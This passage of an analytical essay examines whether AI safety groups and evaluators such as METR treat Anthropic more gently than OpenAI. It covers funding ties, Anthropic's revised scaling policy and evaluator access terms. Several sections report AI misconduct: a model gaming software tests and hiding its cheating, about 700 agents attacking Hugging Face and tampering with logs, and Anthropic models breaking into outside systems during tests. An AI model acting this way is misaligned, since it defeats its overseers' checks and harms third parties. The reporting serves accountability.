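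He still thought other AI companies had behaved much worse, and that Anthropic's final letter did some good by undercutting the claim that SB 1047 would ruin the industry. A fair critic should therefore have been harder on OpenAI than on Anthropic over the bill.

He claimed that Anthropic's opposition made some EA-aligned organizations less willing to spend resources on the bill. This is his most important claim for judging the safety groups because, if true, the company's position affected what they did and not only what they said. But he named no organization. A group with no loyalty to Anthropic could also have decided that the bill was less likely to pass with two leading labs against it, and that the group's money would do more good elsewhere.

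A similar argument followed over New York's RAISE Act, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the bill's fines posed "a real risk to smaller companies". A defender of the bill publicly called Clark's statement misleading and replied that the bill would cover only a few very well-funded companies. Most people wouldn't call a company small if it can spend $100 million training one model, though it may be smaller than Google. Samin called the statement a lie, but showing that would require knowing what Clark believed.

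### The written cases against Anthropic

Samin's essay argued that Anthropic would remain untrustworthy unless its governance changed. The essay's most damaging evidence concerns what Dario Amodei told people about the AI race. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away believing that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI. Samin reported that Nishad Singh, an executive at the crypto exchange FTX, which had also invested in Anthropic, had the same impression. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled that in October 2022 Amodei had described a plan to build leading models for research but release only second-best ones.

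In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it outperformed rivals on most common tests. Anthropic employees later told one critic that holding back had been a strategic priority at the time but never an explicit commitment. The critic listed several possible explanations, including that investors had read too much into Amodei's words, that he had changed his mind, and that he had lied. Since three people separately remembered something similar, Amodei probably gave the impression that Anthropic would hold back, but their accounts can't establish whether he promised it.

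Changes to Anthropic's scaling policy are easier to check. In October 2023, the policy included a promise to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause in training. Later versions left this out, and Samin found no mention of the change in the company's list of revisions. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level of danger before training models at the level below, and acknowledged this only in the next version. In May 2025, a week before releasing a model that needed stronger protection, it relaxed its rule on guarding against theft of the model by employees.

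Anyone can compare these documents, but much of Samin's account of private lobbying depends on confidential sources. He wrote that he had seen supporting documents in some cases. He had no employer to embarrass, which may help explain why he published such an attack when staff at larger groups had not.

A 2025 LessWrong essay argued that Anthropic's leading researchers had acted as moderate accelerationists, people who speed up AI development, by rapidly scaling up OpenAI's language models and then founding a competitor that joined the race. The author thought these two decisions had brought dangerous AI so much closer that no later safety work could make up for it. That judgment depends on how much slower others would have been without them, which is very hard to know. The author also admitted to skipping the details of Anthropic's safety research.

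An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 said the essay was one-sided and many of its factual claims were wrong. The employee had written down in advance what would justify quitting, such as a severe or willful violation of the scaling policy. Another defender said that if people worried about AI risk refused to work at the labs, the jobs would go to people who worried less.

Jaan Tallinn, apparently replying himself, accepted that it was fair to criticize him for investing in Anthropic. But he thought the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, and he didn't think the world would obviously be better if he had refused. Another participant, Wei Dai, had turned down a chance to invest, which would have been very profitable, partly because he didn't want to become "biased in favor of Anthropic in my thoughts and speech".

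The third main attack is about Anthropic's honesty. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025) responds to a Wired interview in which Daniela Amodei said she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and thought the term was a bit outdated. The pseudonymous post contrasts her remarks with the company's many ties to the movement. For example, Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign a well-known EA pledge to give to charity. A reader found that Daniela Amodei's 2017 wedding page described her and Holden Karnofsky as excited about effective altruism.

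Some readers thought it was unkind to quote a wedding page. One defender compared the Amodeis to a founder who used to be Catholic and had hired some Catholics but could still honestly say the company wasn't Catholic. The comparison supports Daniela Amodei's right to stop identifying with EA, but it doesn't make "not the expert" a candid answer from someone married to a co-founder of two of EA's main institutions.

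burner2 received a score of 319 from EA Forum readers. The site's members were evidently willing to reward an attack on Anthropic's honesty, at least when it cost them only a vote. The pseudonym may mean that the author feared the consequences of signing it, but people use pseudonyms on the forum for many other reasons.

### When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In earlier versions, the company had promised not to train or release models beyond certain levels of ability without matching safeguards, even if that meant stopping. Version 3 turned those safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of its safety goals. It would keep its original commitments only if it had a substantial lead over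 its rivals, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*.

Anthropic's main justification, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI, was that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. GovAI also noted Anthropic's argument that the old rules had given it a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous.

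Karnofsky gave the fullest defense in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had developed the idea of such policies with METR in 2023 and led Anthropic's work on the new version. He wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal. He had wanted companies to work harder on safeguards, test practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks.

Karnofsky thought the policy had worked well when its targets were ambitious but achievable. It had pushed many teams at Anthropic to work together to stop users from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. The next targets were much harder. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that within two years they would have models whose safeguards had to withstand attacks by governments. Karnofsky saw no way to meet that standard in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's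 work almost as severely.

He also no longer believed there was a clear line between safe and dangerous models. Anthropic had added protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from its new model was low. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expected that pausing in such circumstances would make the company look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors raise money and hire staff.

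His readers' main objection was that people had relied on the promise. One participant said that when he asked Anthropic employees about the company's earlier promise not to push the frontier, they offered the RSP as the commitment he should hold them to. He said they told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. He thought a rule was not a commitment if the company could rewrite it when it became inconvenient.

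Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important plans because of it. His own earlier writing had suggested that companies reserve the right to abandon their commitments if a reckless rival was close to overtaking them. That largely clears him of changing his story, but it doesn't clear the company, because the participant was complaining about what other Anthropic staff had told him, and Karnofsky himself wished that the original policy had given less of an impression of binding the company.

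Other readers raised different problems:

- One argued that the European Union's code of practice already tells companies that sign it to go ahead only if they judge a model's risks acceptable. This seemed to contradict Karnofsky's view that governments were nowhere near requiring such restraint.
- One was astonished that people could write so much about the change without mentioning that Karnofsky's wife was about to become a billionaire.
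- One asked whether Anthropic would now go ahead however dangerous its models became. Karnofsky's post had denied this, but the new policy mainly requires the company to explain such a decision in its risk report.

Not everyone was hostile. One reader called the new approach great and the old promises a mistake. Another, who had earlier disagreed with the critics about scaling policies, conceded that their view had held up better. METR staff also commented, but mostly about METR's own purpose. One described its approach as "boring and neutral and straightforward" and said it aimed to explain, not persuade. An evaluator with this approach might say little about a broken promise even if it had no ties to the company.

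The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a question of trust and wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many of its earlier commitments. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, was blunter. He wrote that the principle of building only what a company could confidently make safe was "dead", and that "will not" would be more accurate than Anthropic's claim that it "cannot" commit to some practices alone. Because Transformer is EA-funded and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, this is good evidence that such funding does not always prevent criticism of the company.

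Hashim also praised Anthropic in the same article for refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute dominated the week's headlines, and he described the new RSP as buried beneath them. The timing is another reason for the limited public reaction, since many people were hearing about Anthropic that week mainly as a company standing up to the government.

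The change was also awkward for the Anthropic employee who had written down reasons to quit. A LessWrong reader asked why version 3 did not violate the policy, and what would. A company that follows its own procedure for changing a rule hasn't technically broken it, so the employee's test might not cover the change that critics cared about most. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

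OpenAI's closest known equivalent is its failure to give the superalignment team the computing power it had promised. Jan Leike complained about this publicly when he resigned, and in 2025 the Not for Private Gain campaigners included the broken promise in their letter to two attorneys general. Anthropic's retreat led to essays and long arguments, but no known formal appeal of this kind.

The two cases differ in ways that favor Anthropic. Anthropic announced its decision, gave reasons and let a senior employee answer critics at length, while outsiders learned of OpenAI's failure from people who were leaving. OpenAI's critics could also fight a restructuring plan that officials had the power to block. But Anthropic's promise was arguably more important, because it had pledged to stop if it could not make its models safe, while OpenAI had pledged resources to one research team.

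### Better conduct or favoritism?

Anthropic's better behavior explains a good deal of the difference in criticism. People stood to lose much less under its secret agreements than under OpenAI's, and it ended up mildly in favor of a bill that OpenAI opposed. Zach Stein-Perlman's independent scorecard rated it above OpenAI. Anthropic also answered its critics more politely. Anthropic's McCandlish asked people to "keep up the pressure on us", while OpenAI sent subpoenas to several of its critics.

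Being better than OpenAI can justify criticizing Anthropic less, but some criticism is still warranted because most of its marks on that scorecard were low. Anthropic also asked for more trust than its rivals by presenting itself as the company that put safety first, so it makes sense to judge it partly against its own promises.

Friendship, money and hopes of influence are more plausible explanations for any favoritism toward Anthropic than fear of retaliation, because the field's ties to Anthropic became stronger as its ties to OpenAI weakened. If groups had chosen targets to avoid retaliation, they would have criticized Anthropic and left OpenAI alone, since OpenAI was more likely to retaliate.

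An EA Forum commenter suggested that people could soften their criticism of Anthropic, hit OpenAI "extra-hard", or support policies that happened to suit Anthropic because their funders had money in the company, even if those funders would never punish them. The commenter gave no example. Another commenter, who admitted to speculating, suggested that some people who had been disappointed by OpenAI wanted to keep believing in Anthropic. Such people would be sincere, so there would be no hidden criticism to find.

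Job listings at 80,000 Hours allow a small direct comparison of how it treats the two companies. After it narrowed its OpenAI listings, it kept recommending jobs at Anthropic. A LessWrong commenter who looked at the Anthropic listings in 2025 thought 80,000 Hours mostly applied a similar limit there, but doubted that some of the jobs would help safety except by making Anthropic more powerful. If 80,000 Hours rejected equivalent jobs at OpenAI, that would be favoritism unless it had a good reason to think a more powerful Anthropic would make the world safer. Its staff may well believe that, but then they should be able to explain what Anthropic would have to do to change their minds.

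### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation tested how Anthropic's friends would treat a critic from inside the company. He left in September 2026, before his equity had vested and about two months before Anthropic's shares began trading. In a public thread, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with human lives. Coxon gave up equity he could have earned by staying, and Daniel Kokotajlo had risked equity he had already earned at OpenAI, so it is hard to dismiss either as self-interested.

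People at groups supported by Tallinn's fund helped spread Coxon's thread, which named Anthropic when bad publicity could have hurt its share sale. This is better evidence that grantees are free to speak than a general statement that they are.

It was still a fairly easy test, because Coxon had attacked both companies over a race that many of these people already wanted to slow, and they could share a post without committing their employers to it. Days later, Dario Amodei himself called for a slower pace. Anthropic's friends would face a harder test if a departing employee had evidence that Anthropic alone had broken a specific safety rule. A safety group would then have to decide whether to demand an explanation under its own name.

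## Can evaluators who depend on a lab's cooperation publish unwelcome findings?

Evaluators are more likely than other safety groups to find out that a lab has broken a safety rule, because they test its models and sometimes read its internal documents. They also depend on the lab more directly than a grantee depends on a donor, because a grantee can look for another donor, but only Anthropic can let an outsider test an unreleased Claude model.

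### What labs provide and what they ask for

Anyone can pay to test a released model, but an evaluator needs the lab's help to test a model before release or to read its raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Large tests are also expensive because they use many tokens, the units of text that labs charge for. Only the lab can supply internal facts, such as what its agents did during training.

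In return, the lab can ask for secrecy, the right to review a text before publication, or a say over timing and scope. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by codename. The policy also covers METR's relationships with labs and its funding. These rules protect trade secrets, but a researcher who learns something troubling may be unable to publish it or even discuss it with most colleagues.

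A lab can also withdraw its cooperation. METR once explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had only tried out informal procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and did not yet have formal access commitments. Without such a commitment, a lab that disliked a finding could leave METR out next time without breaking a promise.

Evaluators disagree about whether to take the labs' money. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, though the labs give it tokens. AVERI, an institute that audits AI companies, also refuses cash from the leading labs and their executives but accepts credits for using the models of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

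Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, generally asks labs to pay the market rate. It therefore needs donors less than METR does, but it has a reason to want repeat business. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lists its safeguards: it refuses payment that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from the companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. These safeguards don't stop a lab from hiring a different evaluator. Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested that the industry could pool its money to pay for audits, which would make each evaluator less dependent on any one client.

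A lab's right to approve publications is most worrying when readers can't see what it has blocked. Suppose 30% of evaluations produce embarrassing findings and labs block half of those. Only about 18% of the published evaluations would then contain embarrassing findings. Readers could correct for this if evaluators announced each project at the start, but METR's secrecy about unreleased models rules that out.

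### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, published FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original and very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it, but the first version of Epoch's paper about the benchmark did not mention this. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. At about the same time, Epoch published a new version of the paper in which it thanked OpenAI for its support.

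A LessWrong user complained in January 2025 that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologized on the site. He explained that Epoch's contract had prevented it from naming its funder until around the launch of o3, and from revealing that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch had told some contributors, but not all, that a lab was paying, without saying which one.

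Epoch did not name OpenAI because doing so would have breached its contract. But Epoch had agreed to that contract, and Besiroglu acknowledged that it should have negotiated harder for the right to inform contributors. Epoch also made a separate mistake, for which it alone was responsible, by telling only some contributors that a lab was involved. A mathematician who objected to helping an AI company would have wanted to know that before writing a problem.

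Some readers also suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to, and that Epoch was holding back some problems to check results independently. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but a verbal promise was weak protection for a test whose results OpenAI would use to advertise its models.

Epoch did later publish a result that was awkward for OpenAI, its client. In April 2025 it tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, much lower than the one OpenAI had announced. That didn't prove the earlier claim false, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model with more computing power, and the set of problems had changed too.

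EA money doesn't explain this affair well, because the restriction came from Epoch's contract with OpenAI for one project. Open Philanthropy had no known part in the secrecy, though it gave Epoch about $13.2 million between June 2022 and April 2024, according to the grants listed in Epoch AI's *Funders*. Epoch has since found other money for the benchmark, including $70,000 from Open Philanthropy in March 2025 to improve it and a later grant from Schmidt Sciences for a set of unsolved problems, according to Epoch AI's *Support Us*.

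### METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it could not reliably measure the time horizon of OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated these attempts, and METR didn't consider any of the values reliable.

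OpenAI had given METR the final model, its raw chain of thought and answers to questions about the company's risks. In exchange, OpenAI's communications and legal staff "required review and approval of this post", as METR disclosed at the top. METR had already disclosed a non-disclosure agreement and legal review in its 2025 report on GPT-5, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*.

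OpenAI approved a post saying that its new model cheated at a record rate, which is good evidence that a lab with a veto doesn't always use it. But OpenAI would have gained little by blocking the post, because it had already admitted in its system card that the model sometimes cheated and fabricated research results, as R&D World reported.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* observed that METR also used much of its short summary to reassure readers. METR argued that it was a good sign about some of OpenAI's safety practices that the company had detected and reported such obvious misbehavior. The argument is reasonable, but because the text had to be approved, readers can't tell whether METR included it because it believed it or to get the criticism past the lawyers.

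Apollo, which also had early access, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than the previous model to say it knew it was being tested. If it still noticed the tests but no longer mentioned them, evaluators would have more trouble judging how it behaved when it thought it wasn't being watched.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had more access but only six days to investigate the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

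METR's findings were embarrassing. People had believed there were one or two attacking agents until METR counted about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). In a post with the same title as METR's report, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheat, and even tried to tamper with logs.

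OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 7 to 13 July. That may have been the natural period, but control over scope can be more powerful than redaction, because a lab can exclude an earlier incident without deleting anything from the report. The investigators studied the agents' behavior and motives. Whether OpenAI's managers had taken sensible precautions is a different question, and perhaps a more uncomfortable one for the company. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day as the investigators (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so the public got both accounts at once.

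A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for "extremely restrictive terms for access". The commenter wanted labs to give investigators the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. METR has also asked for much more access, so that investigators can run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

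One of the investigators was more outspoken in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Its subtitle calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The writer stressed that these opinions did not represent METR or the other investigators. People who read only METR's official publications would underestimate how alarmed some of its staff are.

### Has METR been as hard on Anthropic?

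METR has seen a good deal of Anthropic's unpublished material. In a pilot, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and supplied more evidence in writing and in conversation. METR commented publicly on the redactions, and both organizations revised their texts during the review.

Such a review can improve a lab's conduct while leaving the public less criticism to read. If METR points out a bad argument in a draft and Anthropic fixes it, the published report looks better than the draft did. METR dealt with this problem well in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published its reviews of two versions of the report, with an appendix on how the reviews differed (METR 2026). For another Anthropic report that year, METR saw five passages the company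 had withheld from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*.

METR acknowledged after the 2025 pilot that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. A favorable review is therefore less reassuring, whatever METR's staff think of Anthropic.

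METR's most damaging findings of 2026 were about OpenAI, but OpenAI's agents had also caused the larger known incident. There is now a comparable case at Anthropic, whose models broke into other organizations' systems three times during tests. Anthropic promised to work with METR on an independent review. The earliest break-in was in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic published by Rep. Casar's office. The letter asked whether Anthropic would publish METR's findings in full. A frank report on the break-ins would be the best evidence yet that METR can publish findings that embarrass Anthropic, as it has with OpenAI.

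### Do Moskovitz's shares pay for METR?

Kevin Bass's September 2026 post against METR got nearly 5 million views within days. He wrote that Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion into Good Ventures, where they made up most of the portfolio, and that Good Ventures then funded METR and many other groups that warn about AI. Bass concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation.

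| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A Moskovitz foundation owns Anthropic shares | Established: he confirmed it |
| The shares were worth more than $7.7 billion | Inferred from an upper limit |
| They were most of Good Ventures' portfolio | Unconfirmed, and doubtful at that price |
| Good Ventures funds METR | Unconfirmed: METR's donor list doesn't name it |
| The same funders support the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Established for Coefficient Giving |
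| Anthropic pays METR | Wrong about cash, but it does provide free tokens |

Moskovitz answered that the shares "are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit", according to Protos. Forbes had described the new owner only as an unnamed nonprofit vehicle. The Good Ventures Foundation's latest available tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets, but it lumps private investments together, so we can't tell from it whether the foundation holds Anthropic shares.

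The $7.7 billion seems to come from a Forbes estimate that the stake was *at most* 0.8% of Anthropic, which was valued at $965 billion in May 2026. Bass presented this maximum as a minimum. Even at $7.7 billion, the shares would have been about 43% of Good Ventures' total assets if it still had about $10.1 billion in other assets. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's November debut, a 0.8% stake would be worth $12 billion, or about 54% of the total, so that claim may since have become true.

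The link to METR is the weakest. METR thanks the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and many others, but doesn't name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. The list is incomplete, though, and it includes pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy. Outsiders can't identify the original donors to those funds.

METR has some indirect funding ties. It began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center and separated from it in 2023, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). The center had received an Open Philanthropy grant in 2022. Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation under contract, and METR now lists him among its technical staff.

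METR's better-documented tie to an Anthropic investor is with Jaan Tallinn. METR acknowledges on its donor page that it received money recommended by his Survival and Flourishing Fund. This supports a narrower version of Bass's complaint, that a person with a stake in Anthropic helps fund its evaluator, but it doesn't show that the money changed a finding.

Alexander Berger replied that the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving. That answered a narrower point than Bass had raised, because a richer Good Ventures can pay for more of the grants that Coefficient recommends. One person responded that Coefficient's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. The marriage is another real tie, but it doesn't establish that Coefficient pays METR.

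METR says in its conflict policy that it has never taken payment for an assessment that names a company. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading labs. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written that METR was open to such donations, as long as they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half its funding (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*). METR has therefore given up a source of money that would have tied it more closely to the labs, at a time when many of their employees were getting rich.

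Even if Bass were right about every link, METR would have little money to lose by criticizing Anthropic. Suppose Good Ventures held $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares and $10 billion in other assets, and had supplied all of the $71 million in new commitments that METR announced for the previous six months. If a METR finding cut Anthropic's value by 5%, the foundation would lose $385 million, about 2% of its assets. If it then cut its spending in proportion, METR would lose about $1.5 million. Losing access to Anthropic's unreleased models would harm METR's work far more. A donor could also punish METR deliberately, but Bass's argument rests on the value of the shares.

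People arguing about this money also cite a total of $336 million. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* traces that figure to a LessWrong analysis of everything Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety since 2017, so it is not a total for METR or for Anthropic's evaluators. It is also out of date, since Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $352 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in August 2026 alone.

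### Evaluators with desks at the lab

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access to AI labs. Besides testing finished models, the evaluators would check whether a lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for other labs.

That month Anthropic announced an eight-week agreement giving METR access to employees and internal transcripts. On 15 October it said that six METR staff were working in its offices with company equipment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that their access to internal tools was similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories defined in advance, and it decides whether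 a passage falls into one of them.

On paper, these terms are better than those METR accepted for its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. They are close to the terms of its May Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models. Those companies could decide what METR revealed of their unpublished evidence but "had no editorial control", according to METR's announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

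| METR's work in 2026 | What it could see | What the lab controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and unpublished evidence at four companies | Which unpublished evidence METR could reveal |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model before release, its raw chain of thought and answers to questions | Approval of the whole post |
| Hugging Face break-in, August | Evidence of the agents' behavior, over six days at OpenAI | The period covered, and redactions |
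| Team at Anthropic, October | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff see them | Redactions in categories set in advance |

An embedded team's main advantage is that it can look for problems the lab hasn't reported. OpenAI chose the dates of the Hugging Face investigation after the fact. Someone already working inside a company might notice an incident its managers had missed, such as the break-in Anthropic took three months to discover. An evaluator who watches training can also ask the people who decided a model was safe enough for their reasons while they still remember them.

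But six people can't watch a whole company, and they will spend their days with the staff whose work they judge. Gyges argued that METR was too close to Anthropic before it moved in. In addition to the social ties it had disclosed, METR worked from a research center that also hosted people from the labs. Gyges thought METR might have to stop assessing Anthropic if it were held to the independence rules for accountants, who normally cannot audit someone they have lived with or dated.

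Gyges' most serious objection was that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their conclusions. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could tell the public, which would embarrass a company that now has shareholders, but the redaction rules might still apply to what METR had learned.

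Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said at a conference on the day of Anthropic's announcement that nobody can compare evaluators' results if their methods are inconsistent, and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Outsiders may therefore have to take an embedded team's word for what it found, much as METR had to take Anthropic's word in 2025. Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face about separate evaluation work. A second evaluator with different funders and friends could check some of METR's conclusions.

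Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If a government paid the evaluators and gave them a legal right to stay, Anthropic could no longer end the arrangement on its own.

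## Will Anthropic's new wealth make its critics less independent?

METR can afford to refuse donations from lab employees because it has many other donors. Smaller safety groups may find that harder. The shares that Anthropic, its founders and its staff have promised to charity and other public purposes are worth about $250 billion at the offering price. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to KSL.

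Until now, the worry was mainly that a few donors also owned part of Anthropic. The new donors would include the people who run the company and thousands of its employees.

### What the promises are worth

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. The price fell as low as $73.85 the following week, then reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. The promises are almost all in shares, so their value moves with the price.

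The largest is the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity. The seven founders together hold about 1.7 billion shares, based on the prospectus figures reported by Financial Express. At the offering price, 80% of that was worth about $113 billion, close to the $112 billion that KSL reported. Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged shares of their own, and the company has reserved more than 550 million shares to match their gifts.

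| Promise | Shares | At the $73.85 low | At the $83 offering price | At the $122.18 record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% | 1,361 million | $101 billion | $113 billion | $166 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | about 850 million | $63 billion | $71 billion | $104 billion |
| Company's matching gifts | about 550 million | $41 billion | $46 billion | $67 billion |
| Employees' pledges | about 240 million | $18 billion | $20 billion | $29 billion |

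The last row is the least certain. It relies on a TechCrunch estimate, cited in UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, that employees had pledged about $23 billion at a share price near $95. The $156 billion in that headline seems to exclude the founders' gifts, because the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching gifts already add up to that amount. The rows may also overlap a little if the company matches some of the founders' gifts.

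### Which promises are binding?

Dagens PS pointed out that the founders' pledges are voluntary and that they can withdraw them. A founder who backed out would be embarrassed but would not owe anyone the money.

Anthropic promised some of its own shares to the Public Benefit Fund. Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, reported that the fund needed stockholders' approval and would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic. UA.News later described the fund as having received the shares. Anthropic still controls the money until the fund gives it to somebody else. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political contributions.

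The fund could also grow, because the board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises by 50%. The first threshold is about $124.50 a share, and the record price on 3 December was within 2% of it. If the price crosses that threshold, the board could add shares worth roughly $42 billion, but would not have to.

The matching gifts look firmer, because the company described them in its prospectus as obligations under pledges made before 30 September. But the company owes the match only if the employee donates.

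Very little of this money has moved yet. Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026) reports that the share sale raised about $91.6 billion for Anthropic, while existing shareholders sold only about 23.6 million shares, worth roughly $2 billion. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some had an earlier chance in February 2026, when Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares.

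The known payments are small by comparison. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February and $50 million to the city of San Francisco in November. Transformer reported that by March, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians who support AI safeguards. Anthropic has also pledged $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. How much its employees have already given to safety groups is unknown.

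The delay could affect what groups say. A director who hopes for a large gift next spring has a reason to be polite about Anthropic this winter. There is no documented case of this, and one would be hard to find because hoping for a gift leaves no grant record.

### How the money could reach safety groups

The matching scheme gives individual employees a lot of influence over where the money goes. Anthropic adds three shares for every share an early employee donates and one for every share a newer employee donates. An early employee who gives $1 million can therefore bring a charity $4 million, and a safety group that refuses the gift on principle forgoes the full $4 million. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that roughly half of Anthropic's employees take part.

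Employees can give to a group directly or put their shares into a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The donor gives up the shares permanently, gets any tax deduction immediately, and recommends grants later. The shares can sit in the account for years, and outsiders may not learn who recommended a particular grant.

Wealthy employees with little spare time may prefer to give through an adviser. Coefficient Giving invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds for particular causes, including AI safety. Transformer named Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as other advisers likely to attract these employees. Money could also come through Anthropic's own fund. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’* quoted the company as saying it might make "large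 donations to traditional nonprofits".

Much of the money will go to causes other than AI safety. Employees who rely on GiveWell will mostly pay for malaria nets, medicines and vaccines. Animal charities also expect donations, and at least one founder plans to give to the Trump administration's savings accounts for children.

In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) objected to so much money going to people who think they know better than everyone else how to spend it. But it isn't clear how many of Anthropic's employees identify with EA. Dagens PS cited a Financial Times count of more than 60 current and former employees who had signed an EA pledge to give away at least 10% of their income. That is equal to about 1% of Anthropic's staff of 5,300, though others may hold similar views without signing.

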